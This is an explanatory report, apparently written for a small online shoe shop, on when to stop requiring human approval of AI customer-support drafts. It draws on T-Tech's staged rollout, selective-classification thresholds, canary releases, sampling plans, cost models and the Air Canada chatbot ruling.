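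*Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) distinguishes two ways to choose a threshold. A company can fix the error rate it will accept and automate as much as that allows, or it can fix the share it wants to automate and accept whatever error rate results. The shop should do the first. If it lowers the threshold to 0.80 because it has reviewers for only 200 drafts, its error rate will depend on how many drafts it can review instead of how much error it is willing to accept.

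How many cases a threshold lets a system handle safely depends on the task. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, held an image-recognition system to a 2% error rate, with 99.9% probability, while it answered for almost 60% of the images. An answer counted as right if the correct label was among the system's five best guesses. *Budgeted Act-or-Defer Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation with Local Reliability Bounds* (2026) let language models answer exam questions or pass them on. On one broad set of questions, a looser risk limit doubled the share they answered, from 32.8% to 65.6%, while accuracy fell from 97.9% to 95.1%. On two other sets, the method answered nothing until the limit was quite loose. The shop could likewise find that no threshold for complaints is both safe and useful.

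Such guarantees depend on future cases resembling the ones used to set the threshold. For this reason, *Certified Selective Automation of LLM Agent Evaluation* (2026), which applies a threshold to the automatic grading of AI agents, recertifies the system after retraining. A customer-service agent likewise needs a new threshold when the returns policy or the model changes.

### T-Tech's four stages

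*Learning Selective LLM Autonomy from Copilot Feedback in Enterprise Customer Support Workflows* (April 2026) is the fullest published account of a staged release in customer support. It describes an AI agent at T-Tech that learned to do both parts of a support worker's job, which are chatting with customers and clicking through set procedures in the company's software.

The logging stage typically lasts a week or one business cycle. During this stage, the software recorded what workers saw and did. Each record held the last 30 chat messages, the customer's profile, the open procedure and the worker's next action. T-Tech trained a small language model to predict that action. On past cases, it predicted the right kind of action 79% of the time, compared with 48% for the best of the larger general-purpose models, which worked from instructions alone. Those general-purpose models date from 2025,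 and T-Tech didn't build a full agent around any of them.

The copilot stage is the approval arrangement described earlier, in which the AI agent stops only before a critical action (sending a message or ending the conversation). If the worker rejects the suggestion, she does the work herself until the next critical action, and her correction becomes training data. Adding 40,000 corrections to 170,000 ordinary records hardly changed the model's accuracy on ordinary cases, but raised it from 14.9% to 25.7% on the kind of case that workers had rejected. The model still got about three-quarters of those harder cases wrong, which is a good reason to keep people on them.

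For the calibration stage, T-Tech trained a second model, the critic, on the workers' decisions to accept or reject proposed actions. The critic reads the conversation and the proposed action and estimates the probability that a worker would accept it. The AI agent carries out a critical action only if this probability reaches the threshold. A person still confirms the final step of every session, and can reject it to repair earlier mistakes before the session closes. In the automation stage, this final confirmation can also be removed once closures are reliable enough.

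T-Tech sets the threshold so that workers would have accepted more than a target share, such as 90%, of the critical actions that the critic lets through. The team estimates this precision on copilot records held out of training, then adjusts the threshold during calibration while tracking how often workers reject the final step or have to repair something.

A 90% target for each action can still leave many sessions with at least one action that workers would have rejected. If a session has three critical actions, each with an independent 90% chance of being acceptable, workers would have accepted all three in only 73% of sessions. But many rejections are matters of taste, so fewer than 10% of the actions may be wrong. A bad action also counts as a success if tired workers tend to accept it, and the critic will have learned from those acceptances.

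On past decisions, the critic had a precision of 74.7%, compared with 70.8% for a simpler method that used the AI agent's own confidence as the score. That's a modest gain, given that the critic requires training a second model. The figures seem to average over accepted and rejected actions, so they don't show whether the system met the 90% target.

The paper is inconsistent about which actions the AI agent can take without human approval. Its method section lets the agent carry out any critical action that the critic approves, including sending a message, but its ethics statement says that sending messages requires explicit human approval. If that were always so, sessions could hardly finish without a person. A company copying the design would need to decide for itself whether a person must approve each message.

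### What workers accepted and rejected

The acceptance rates from the copilot stage support removing the approval requirement one type of action at a time, with free-text messages last. Workers accepted 84.81% to 91.7% of suggested closures, clicks and transfers, but only 50.81% of suggested free-text messages.

For its analysis of 9,370 rejections, T-Tech had staff sort them into seven groups, read 100 from each and scale up the results.

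| Estimated reason for the rejection | Share |
|---|---|
| The AI agent was wrong | 43.2% |
| The suggestion was acceptable | 37.2% |
| The AI agent lacked the information or the ability | 6.9% |
| Other | 12.7% |

If the same 37.2% applied to rejected messages, about 69% of all suggested messages would have been acceptable, still well below the rates for the other actions. The true share may be higher, because workers often rewrote a message just to soften it or add an emoji.

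In a fifth of the rejections, the AI agent proposed closing the conversation and the worker continued it instead. Workers accepted most closures, but it still makes sense that T-Tech withdrew approval for this final step last. A customer whose conversation is closed too early must start again, whereas a wrong click can usually be corrected.

Some of the faults had little to do with the AI agent's judgment. T-Tech estimated that up to 26% of rejections may have come from how the software trimmed the conversation before passing it to the model. Others arose because a customer had sent a photo, the case needed a phone call, or workers knew about an outage that no system had recorded. Collecting more approvals wouldn't fix these problems. The shop would have to repair the software or set rules that send such cases to people.

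### Three live tests

T-Tech ran three tests that assigned customers to groups at random. The time in the table is the average that workers actively spent per customer, counting sessions that needed no worker as zero.

| What T-Tech compared | Customers per group | Days | Time before | Time after | Stated change | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People alone, then selective automation | 15,500 | 7 | 227.37 s | 139.15 s | −39% | −42% to −35% |
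| An older scripted bot, then selective automation | 77,000 | 32 | 124.67 s | 104.72 s | −16% | −20% to −12% |
| Final confirmation by a person, then none | 17,000 | 7 | 187.66 s | 150.13 s | −25% | −28% to −23% |

The last row is the most relevant to withdrawing approval because it isolates one human check. Dropping that confirmation cut the time per customer from 187.66 to 150.13 seconds, a saving of about 38 seconds. This is a 20% fall, not the reported 25%, and 20% lies outside the stated interval. The team may have mistakenly divided by the shorter time, which gives 25%.

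In automation mode, 45% of sessions finished without a worker. This includes sessions in which the AI agent was waiting for a reply that the customer never sent. If the customer wrote again later, the software counted a new session. Some of the 45% may therefore be sessions in which the customer gave up.

Quality didn't clearly change in any of the tests. T-Tech's blind evaluators scored 400 conversations per group each day on a 100-point scale. This is good evidence against a large drop, but rare disasters may barely affect an average score. If 1% of conversations fell from 90 points to zero, the average would fall by only 0.9 points, which is probably too little to distinguish from chance after a week of scoring at this rate.

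All of this comes from one company, whose workers follow standard procedures on screens that software can read. T-Tech hasn't tested the method where work is less structured, and it says both the AI agent and the critic may get worse on rare requests in ways that don't show up in overall figures. A small shop couldn't easily train two models on its own records, but it could use the same order of stages and replace the critic with simple rules.

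### From 1% of customers to all of them

A canary release also limits the share of customers who get unreviewed replies. At Nubank, Gupta and colleagues start new versions at 1% to 5% of traffic and watch ratings, errors, handoffs and the share of requests resolved without a person. They launched each version of the card-delivery agent at 1%. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* suggests sending 5% to 10% of traffic to the new version for 24 to 48 hours and returning to the old one immediately if the measures worsen.

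These shares suit companies with a lot of traffic. For the shoe shop, 5% of order-status questions over two days is only 50 questions, and an agent that gets 2% of such questions wrong has a 36% chance of getting all 50 right. The shop should stay at 5% for 12 days to get 300 questions. It should also assign by customer rather than by message, so that someone who writes twice gets the same treatment both times and the shop can count repeat contacts.

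A rollout can expand by region and language instead of by percentage of traffic. *From Monolithic Blending to Agentic Orchestration* (2026) describes a conversational assistant that began with replayed traffic, moved to a small share of live traffic and then expanded this way. The old system stayed available throughout. The team logged each part of the assistant separately, so it could roll back a faulty part and keep the rest.

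*Learning from Unreliable Operator References* describes T-Tech's referral agent, which is limited by both category and action. It answers only questions about referral programmes, can look things up but not change anything, and hands over requests that need more. T-Tech required in advance that fewer than 5% of reviewed conversations contain a critical error.

T-Tech then released the agent in steps. For nine days, the old bot, an outside model and three of T-Tech's own candidates each served 10% of the eligible traffic. Assessors checked 800 conversations from each candidate without knowing which system had produced them. All three candidates met the standard, with critical errors in 0.9%, 2.8% and 3.1% of conversations. T-Tech then gave the best candidate 45% of the traffic for eight days and the old bot another 45%. Workers' time per customer fell by 30.4%, and the agent took over only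 after that.

The 5% limit is generous. It may be tolerable for answers about referral bonuses, but at the shoe shop it would allow seven or eight serious refund errors a day.

### Checking after launch

Once the shop stops requiring approval for drafts that score above a threshold, reviewers no longer check the cases the AI agent handles alone, so the shop would no longer find out about confident mistakes. It should therefore keep sending a random share of the high-scoring drafts to a reviewer, who shouldn't be told that the score was high.

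T-Tech kept reviewing its referral agent. In 19 days, assessors read 13,615 consultations, about 700 a day, and found an error of some kind in 12.07%, compared with 9.3% during the eight-day test. Customers' ratings were also lower, at about 4.1 out of 5 compared with 4.4. The share of conversations closed without a worker rose from 80.8% to between 84% and 88%, so a team that tracked only this figure would have seen only improvement. T-Tech cautions that the mix of requests and the samples may have differed, and part of the rise in errors could be chance.

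Factories faced the same problem long ago. *A Criterion to Limit Inspection Effort in Continuous Sampling Plans* (1958) describes a rule by H. F. Dodge for goods on a conveyor belt. The inspector checks every item until a set number in a row are good, then checks only a fraction of them. As soon as a defect is found, the inspector goes back to checking every item.

Suppose the shop reviews every order-status reply until 100 in a row are right, and then one in ten at random, before it goes out. If errors are independent and reviewers catch all of them, Dodge's rule gives these long-run averages:

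| The AI agent's error rate | Replies that reviewers check | Wrong replies that reach customers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 15% | 0.4% |
| 2% | 46% | 1.1% |
| 5% | 95% | 0.3% |

Reviewers check more replies when the agent makes more errors. Customers receive the most wrong replies from a middling agent, which is good enough to avoid full review for long stretches, but even then only about 1.1% of replies are wrong and get through. That limit no longer holds if reviewers miss errors, because the wrong reply is sent and full review doesn't resume. *Standard Practice for Single- and Multi-Level Continuous Sampling*, an industrial standard, includes steps for when a second inspector finds a defect that the first one passed. It also covers full inspection that goes on too long, when the right response is to fix the process.

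A small random sample can measure the error rate, but it prevents few errors. *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (2026) uses random checks as a baseline for smarter methods. A company would have to check 99% of decisions at random to keep final errors below 1% however bad the AI is. Checking the doubtful decisions first requires fewer reviews, provided the scores used to identify them predict errors.

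Some errors are also discovered late. A customer may not notice for two weeks that her refund went to an old card. *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (2026) studies systems that block or approve payments and may act alone only while recent checks support doing so. In one of its datasets, the share of decisions the system could automate fell from 75.3% to 42.4% when results arrived seven periods late. Refund replies should therefore move through the stages more slowly than order-status replies, even when the early figures look equally good.

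### Restoring approval for one category

The shop needs to decide in advance what will bring human approval back. T-Tech groups its traffic by topic, and each group has its own AI agent and critic. For each group, it tracks estimated precision, ratings, rejected closures, repairs by workers and customers who come back. If any of these crosses its limit, the software switches off automation for that group alone and returns it to the copilot stage. T-Tech then uses workers' new decisions to retrain the agent and critic, sets a new threshold and recalibrates the group before restoring automation.

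So software can withdraw the AI agent's freedom to reply without approval at once, but the agent regains it only by passing the tests again. This suits the shoe shop too, because a false alarm adds some hours of review, while a missed problem costs customers money.

A trigger based on reviewed samples is reliable but slow. Suppose the shop checks one in ten order-status replies and restores human approval if three or more of the last 100 it checked were wrong. At the normal error rate of 0.5%, any given 100 checks have a 1.4% chance of causing a false alarm. If the rate jumps to 5%, 100 checks have an 88% chance of detecting it. But those checks take two days, and by then about 50 customers have had a wrong answer.

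The shop therefore also needs faster signals, even if they're cruder. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* suggests watching for unusual patterns in the tools an agent uses. In the earlier example of the courier's new tracking codes, the share of replies reporting a lost parcel might rise from 1% to 40% within an hour, and software can detect that without judging individual replies. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (2026), a survey of AI agents that run computer services, also suggests tracking how often the agent declines to act, how often people overrule it, and how many problems fall outside the range it was approved for. T-Tech checks its records every day for screen elements that are new to the AI agent.

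When approval returns, it should cover conversations already under way, since a customer halfway through a faulty exchange needs it most.

Replies in some categories should always need human approval. T-Tech keeps its small groups in the copilot stage because it has too few examples to trust the critic there. Replies to the shoe shop's safety complaints should also need approval, as should replies to any request that fits no category.

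### Earned release and lapsed approval

Vendors increasingly recommend withdrawing approval for one type of request at a time. Reynar recommends approving every reply at first, then letting the agent handle the types it consistently gets right. Sensbot's *Why your AI should draft the reply, not send it* recommends automating a type of case after its drafts have gone out unedited for weeks, with a separate, reversible rule for each type. This test is sound but limited, because an unedited draft shows only that a reviewer accepted it, not that it was correct.

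The amount of evidence required to relax approval varies a great deal. In a design that the small vendor azlabs describes on its blog, five approvals without changes are enough to promote a routine follow-up message. Five clean results in a row rule out only error rates above about 45%. An agent that gets one message in five wrong would pass about a third of the time, even if the reviewer caught every error. That may not matter much for a friendly reminder, but it would for a refund.

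The same design has a middle level at which the system sends a draft automatically if nobody acts on it within two hours. Reviewers are most likely to miss that deadline when they're overloaded. On the Monday after a sale, when the shop has the most angry customers and the most unusual requests, more drafts than usual would go out unread. If the log recorded them as "sent unchanged", they would also raise the acceptance rate, and the AI agent would appear to perform best on the busiest day. A shop with this setting should at least record such replies separately and never count them towards release.

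A manager who switches off approval because the queue is too long has the same problem on a larger scale, because she has chosen the moment by workload and has probably released every category at once, including refunds. She changes the same setting as she would after a successful trial, and customers will notice faster replies in both cases. If she has to relieve the queue, she can release the category with the strongest record and keep the rest under review. A better model isn't a reason to skip the trial either. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* argues that how much an agent may do should depend on repeated evidence from shadow runs and canary releases, however capable the model is.

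## What does approval cost in speed, capacity and consistency, and when is it worth keeping?

Whether approval saves the shoe shop time depends on what it is compared with. Approving good drafts is usually quicker than writing every reply, which support workers would have to do without the AI agent. But approval takes more staff time than letting the agent answer alone, because someone has to read each draft.

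### Reading drafts and writing replies

Let r be the average time a reviewer takes to read and check a draft, w the time she takes to write a reply from scratch, and a the acceptance rate. She reads every draft and writes a reply for the share she doesn't accept, 1 − a, so her average time per reply is r + (1 − a)w. This is less than w only if a is greater than r/w.

If reading takes 60 seconds and writing takes 240, approval saves time only when reviewers accept more than 25% of drafts.

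| Acceptance rate | Reading | Writing, on average | Total | Compared with writing every reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 60 s | 180 s | 240 s | No saving |
| 50% | 60 s | 120 s | 180 s | 25% less |
| 90% | 60 s | 24 s | 84 s | 65% less |

Reviewers accept more drafts from a better AI agent, but they don't read them any faster. Even if they accepted every draft, each reply would still take 60 seconds, so a reviewer could handle at most four times as many replies as she could write herself.

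These are the results for the shop's example day, using the acceptance rates from its log:

| Request category | Tickets | Acceptance rate | Average time with approval | Staff hours with approval | Staff hours if workers write everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order status | 500 | 90% | 84 s | 11.7 | 33.3 |
| Returns | 250 | 70% | 132 s | 9.2 | 16.7 |
| Refunds | 150 | 40% | 204 s | 8.5 | 10.0 |
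| Account changes | 80 | 50% | 180 s | 4.0 | 5.3 |
| Safety or legal complaints | 20 | No drafts | 240 s | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| All tickets | 1,000 | | 125 s | 34.7 | 66.7 |

With staff approving each reply, the AI agent cuts their work by 48%. About two-thirds of the saving comes from order-status questions, and only an hour and a half comes from refunds. If the agent answered everything except complaints without approval, staff would need only 1.3 hours a day, so approval takes 33 hours of staff time a day.

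The model overstates the time edits take, because it counts each edited draft as a complete rewrite. Reviewers edited 185 drafts that day, and if each edit took 90 seconds, the total would fall from 34.7 hours to about 27. The model also counts all the time spent reading a bad draft as wasted, though the reviewer learns about the case as she reads. At the Dutch hospital, clinicians who discarded nearly all of a draft took only 14 seconds longer than those who started from a blank page.

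An estimate of 60 seconds per review may be too optimistic for refunds, since a reviewer who opens the order record and looks up the rule could easily need 120. Approval would then save time only if reviewers accepted more than 50% of drafts. At the shop's acceptance rate of 40%, a refund reply would take 264 seconds on average, longer than writing one from scratch. A manager who judges approval by speed alone will want reviewers to read faster, and reviewers who read faster will probably catch fewer errors.

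### How long customers wait

A reviewer spends an average of 84 seconds on an order-status draft, but the customer waits longer because the draft first sits in a queue. In the simplest model, drafts arrive at random moments and one reviewer handles them all, with review times that vary randomly. Her load is the share of her time that she is busy. When a new draft arrives, an average of load/(1 − load) drafts are ahead of it, including any she is already reviewing. The new draft therefore waits, on average, the length of 4 reviews at a load of 80% and 19 at 95%.

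For order status, a reviewer at 80% load gets about 34 drafts an hour, and the average wait is 5.6 minutes. At 95% load, she gets about 41 drafts an hour and the average wait is nearly 27 minutes. The wait grows this fast because drafts sometimes arrive together, and a busy reviewer can't use earlier idle time to review them.

Drafts wait much less when reviewers share a queue. With five reviewers taking drafts from one queue, the average wait is about 0.5 times the average review time at 80% load and 3.5 times at 95%. CommSlayer's shared queue works this way. If each draft waits for the one worker who owns the ticket, as it can in Freshdesk, the shop loses most of this benefit.

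The formula assumes that someone is always working. Suppose the shop's 1,000 daily tickets arrive evenly around the clock, and five reviewers work from nine to five. At nine o'clock, 667 tickets are waiting. The reviewers can handle about 144 an hour while another 42 arrive, so they catch up at about half past three. A customer who writes outside working hours waits ten hours on average. If the AI agent answered order-status questions without approval, half of the overnight backlog would disappear, and the reviewers would catch up before one o'clock. Customers with refund questions would also wait less, although a person would still approve each reply to them.

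The formula also doesn't hold at peaks. If a sale brings 200 tickets in an hour to a team that can handle 144, the next hour starts with 56 tickets waiting. Some of those customers will write again to ask for news, which gives the reviewers more to read. In CommSlayer, a second message also cancels the draft awaiting approval, so long queues add to the work.

Delay matters more in live chat than in email, because the customer waits again at every turn. If each reply involved a 5.6-minute wait and an 84-second review, a customer would wait 28 minutes over a chat with four replies. Ni reports that chats with human workers at Taobao lasted less than eight minutes on average. A reviewer who approves live chat replies has to stay with the conversation, so she can handle only a few customers at a time. Taobao's workers averaged 2.7 chats at once.

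Customers don't judge a service by speed alone. In the online experiments in *Deploying Chatbots in Customer Service* (2025), people chose a chatbot less often than they would have if they had cared only about their expected time. One major reason was "gatekeeper aversion", a reluctance to start with an imperfect first stage that might transfer them to an expert. An AI agent that answers at once but hands over many conversations may therefore be less attractive than its speed suggests. In approval mode, the customer avoids this transfer because a person is already involved.

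### What suggested replies have saved in practice

Several companies have measured how AI help affects support workers, and their results are a useful check on the 48% saving in the shop's example. These setups were looser than approval mode, though, because workers could ignore a suggestion without making any decision about it. The systems also date from before 2025 and used much weaker models than today's.

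*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) studied a tool based on the language model GPT-3 that a business-software company introduced mainly in late 2020 and early 2021. The data cover 5,172 workers and 3 million chats. Workers with the tool resolved 15% more chats per hour. The average chat time fell by 3.7 minutes from 43 minutes, and workers handled more chats at once. Managers chose when each worker got the tool, which could bias the result, but a small pilot that assigned it at random found similar gains.

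Taobao's assistant saved less time. It suggested a diagnosis and a solution at the start of each chat. For four weeks in January and February 2024, Taobao gave it to 2,895 randomly chosen workers out of 5,940 who had been there for less than a year. Ni reports that access to the assistant shortened chats by 1.1%, or about six seconds, and estimates that actually using it shortened them by 4.2%.

The savings were small partly because workers often ignored the suggestions. They followed 38% of them at the software company and used the assistant in 21.5% of chats at Taobao. With the shop's reading and writing times, approving drafts would be slower than writing replies if only 21.5% of drafts were accepted. The low rate didn't slow Taobao's workers down, probably because they could dismiss two lines of text at a glance, which a reviewer who must decide on a full draft can't do.

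Writing replies is also only part of the job. At Taobao, identifying the problem took 36 seconds of an average 466-second chat. Workers there often had to get a seller or another system to approve the solution, and a faster draft doesn't shorten that wait. At the software company, workers spent most of each chat diagnosing the technical problem. The shoe shop should therefore measure how long whole cases take to resolve before it decides how many reviewers it needs.

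An AI tool can also save time by finding information. *Ask Me Anything* (Rome, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool at the cable company Comcast that answered workers' questions and cited its sources. In a month-long trial in late 2023, chats in which workers searched for something took about 10% less time with this tool than with the old search. A reviewer also has to look things up, so an approval card that shows the order date and the refund rule could shorten r without making her less careful.

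Workers got faster but didn't clearly solve more problems. At the software company, the share of chats they resolved rose by 1.3 percentage points from 82%, which could be due to chance. At Taobao, customers gave slightly higher ratings but were just as likely to return with the same problem within three days. Ni points out that the assistant gave workers no new powers to solve problems, because the company's rules stayed the same.

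The benefits also went mostly to weaker workers. The least skilled fifth at the software company resolved 36% more chats per hour. The most skilled fifth handled slightly more chats per hour, but the quality of their work fell slightly. The split was larger at Taobao, where ratings rose by 0.81 points on a five-point scale for the fifth of workers with the lowest earlier ratings and fell by 0.28 for the top fifth. The rise seems too large for a tool that those workers used in only 39% of chats. Part of both changes may be regression to the mean, since unusually low ratings tend to rise anyway and unusually high ones tend to fall. But this may not fully explain the top workers' decline, because their customers also came back slightly more often, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a similar decline in quality after checking for regression to the mean.

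Taobao's top workers used the assistant less than anyone else, so too much trust in its suggestions is an unlikely explanation. They spent more time in other chats before returning to the customer and replied more slowly in the later stages. If the shop assigns its best support workers to approve drafts, it should check whether those workers' own customers have to write back more often.

Replies can also be too fast. In an experiment with 138 workers and more than 250,000 conversations, summarised by the Harvard Business School AI Institute, AI suggestions made workers reply 22% faster. But when a worker answered very quickly after a chatbot had failed, customers suspected that they were still talking to a bot, and a longer delay improved their mood. According to *Web Appendices for Engaging Customers with AI in Online Chats*, the data run from December 2020 to November 2021, and customers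 may have different expectations of AI now. The finding concerns the pace of a live chat, so it doesn't justify leaving someone in a queue overnight.

More recent trials have gone beyond suggestions. In 2026, T-Tech reported that dropping the final human confirmation saved about 38 seconds per customer. In Taobao's later trial of a supervised AI agent, Wang and colleagues found that the agent's chats became shorter but their ratings fell.

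### Are approved replies more consistent?

Two customers with the same problem should get the same decision from the shop. Approval can make this more likely by removing some of the AI agent's mistakes, but it can also make the decision depend on which reviewer opens the draft.

In the late-refund example, the AI agent offers a refund to the customer's card because nobody has written down the illness rule. If four of the shop's five reviewers know the rule, they change the offer to store credit, but the fifth does not and approves the draft. About 20 in 100 such customers then get the wrong promise. The mistakes are hard to notice because they are scattered through the year.

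Without approval, the AI agent would probably make the wrong promise to all 100 customers, which would be consistent but would lose the shop more money. But the shop could stop the mistake everywhere by adding one rule to the knowledge base. If someone noticed the mistake after the third customer, the AI agent would do less damage than the fifth reviewer does in a year.

An AI agent can also give different answers to the same message. Two agents can both be right 80% of the time but differ in consistency. Suppose Agent A has an 80% chance of being right on every ticket, while Agent B is always right on 80% of tickets and always wrong on the rest. If the shop runs each ticket four times, Agent A gets all four runs right on 41% of tickets and Agent B on 80%. A customer who asks Agent A the same question twice has a 32% chance of getting one right answer and one wrong one. A second attempt never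 helps with Agent B, but the shop can more easily find the tickets it gets wrong because the error appears every time.

An ordinary accuracy test can't tell these agents apart, since it runs each ticket once. The field studies of suggested replies don't settle the matter either, because they measured workers' results and not how much the AI's drafts varied between runs. The shop can measure all three kinds of inconsistency itself:

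| What the shop wants to know | How it can find out |
|---|---|
| How much do reviewers differ? | Give two reviewers the same draft separately and count how often they reach the same decision |
| How much does the AI agent vary? | Run each of 200 old tickets five times, with the same model, rules and order records, and count how often all five decisions match |
| Does one fault affect many customers? | Group confirmed errors by cause and see how many share the largest one |

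In the first two tests, the shop should compare decisions and terms, not wording. It also needs to know which decisions were right, since five identical runs may all be wrong. Small samples give only a rough answer. If two reviewers agree on 40 of 50 drafts, their true rate of agreement could be from about 67% to 89%.

The third test shows how quickly the shop can improve. If 45 of 60 errors come from the missing illness rule, adding that one rule removes three-quarters of them. If the 60 errors have 50 different causes, the shop will probably need reviewers for much longer.

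AI suggestions may make people more consistent too. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found some evidence that less skilled workers began to write more like highly skilled ones. During rare outages, workers were still faster than before they had the tool, which suggests they had learned from it, though the estimates are imprecise. But if the best workers follow more suggestions and contribute fewer solutions of their own, there will be less new material for training later versions of the AI. Greater consistency may also just mean that workers are approving the same drafts with less thought.

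### When approval pays for itself

The shop should keep approval for a request category when the errors it prevents cost more than the review and the delay. For an average ticket, the test is:

error rate × catch rate × cost per error > cost of review + cost of delay

Review costs the reviewer's pay multiplied by r + (1 − a)w, which includes the time spent replacing drafts. The cost of delay is harder to measure, but the shop can count repeat messages, cancelled orders and abandoned chats, and see how much they rise when customers wait longer.

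Suppose a reviewer costs $24 an hour and delay costs the shop an average of 20 cents a ticket. A reviewer takes 84 seconds to handle an order-status draft, which costs 56 cents, so approval costs 76 cents a ticket. If the AI agent is wrong 0.5% of the time, reviewers catch 60% of its errors, and an error costs $10 to fix, then approval prevents 3 cents of damage per ticket. At 500 tickets a day, approval costs the shop $380 and prevents $15 of damage. The shop should stop requiring approval for this category unless a typical error costs more than about $250.

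The choice is less clear for refunds. If 5% of the AI agent's replies contain an error and each error costs $80, approval prevents $2.40 of damage per ticket and costs $1.56, so it is better than letting the agent answer alone. But the shop could also have support workers write the replies. Suppose they make mistakes in 2% of refunds, and that a careful reviewer who takes 120 seconds to read a draft catches 80% of errors instead of 60%.

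| How the shop handles a refund request | Staff time | Delay | Errors that reach customers | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI agent answers alone | $0 | $0 | $4.00 | $4.00 |
| A support worker writes the reply | $1.60 | $0.20 | $1.60 | $3.40 |
| A reviewer spends 60 seconds reading | $1.36 | $0.20 | $1.60 | $3.16 |
| A reviewer spends 120 seconds reading | $1.76 | $0.20 | $0.80 | $2.76 |

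Careful approval is the cheapest option here even though it takes longer than writing the reply. Using the time model alone, the shop would have rejected it. The result depends on the extra minute improving the catch rate, which the shop can test with planted errors. If the catch rate stayed at 60%, careful approval would cost $3.56 and the shop would do better to have its workers write the replies.

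### What a wrong answer cost Air Canada

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, the Civil Resolution Tribunal ordered the airline to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars for an error: $650.88 in damages, $36.14 in interest and $125 in tribunal fees. The damages were the difference between the $1,630.36 that Jake Moffatt paid for two flights and the $979.48 they would have cost at the bereavement fare.

Suppose a reviewer had checked every chatbot answer about bereavement fares. If each check took five minutes at $24 an hour and the delay cost another $1, approval would have cost $3 per answer. If the reviewer caught 60% of errors and each error cost $812, approval would have paid for itself if the chatbot was wrong more than about once in 160 answers. The airline didn't tell the tribunal how its chatbot worked, so the error rate is unknown. But if the chatbot had the wrong rule, it may have given the same wrong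 answer to everyone who asked.

The $812 excludes the staff time the airline spent on months of emails and defending the claim. But most customers who get a wrong answer never go to a tribunal. If only one in ten did, the average error would cost the airline about $81, and approval would pay for itself only if more than 6% of answers were wrong. The other nine customers would still lose hundreds of dollars each. A company that ignores these losses will drop the approval step soonest where customers are least likely to complain.

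The chatbot's answer linked to a page that correctly said customers couldn't apply for the fare after travelling, but this didn't protect the airline. The tribunal saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of the website against another, and held the airline responsible for all of it. A link to the shoe shop's returns policy therefore may not excuse a bad promise from its AI agent.

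Approval would have helped only if a reviewer had been available immediately. Moffatt used the chatbot on the day their grandmother died and booked a flight for the next day, so an answer the following morning would have been too late. The reviewer would also have needed to see the chatbot's wrong sentence, because talking to an employee doesn't provide a check on the AI unless the employee knows what it told the customer. Moffatt phoned the airline the same day and learned the approximate fare, but there was no evidence that the employee mentioned applying afterwards.

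Catching one error could have been worth far more than $812. In February 2023, nearly three months after Moffatt's first application, the airline said it had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot. If a reviewer had recognised the mistake in November, the airline could have corrected the rule before other customers relied on it. The calculation above treats errors as separate events, so it undervalues approval when one fault affects many people. This extra value is greatest in the first weeks, when reviewers are most likely to find faults nobody knew about.

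Later, the shop can get much of the same warning by checking only a sample. Checking one in ten order-status replies costs $28 a day in staff time instead of $280, and nine in ten customers don't have to wait. A fault that affects every customer will still show up in the sample quickly, but one that affects a single customer will probably be missed.

The shop also needs enough experienced people to bring approval back. According to the Tuck School of Business, the payments company Klarna replaced most of its customer-service representatives with AI in 2024, then brought people back because the AI struggled with complex problems and nuanced conversations. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite industry estimates that losing a support worker in the United States costs $10,000 to $20,000. If the shop dismissed two reviewers to save $280 a day on order status and then had to replace them, it would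 take 71 to 143 days of savings to cover the cost. It would be safer to move them to refunds and complaints until the AI agent has worked alone through a busy season.
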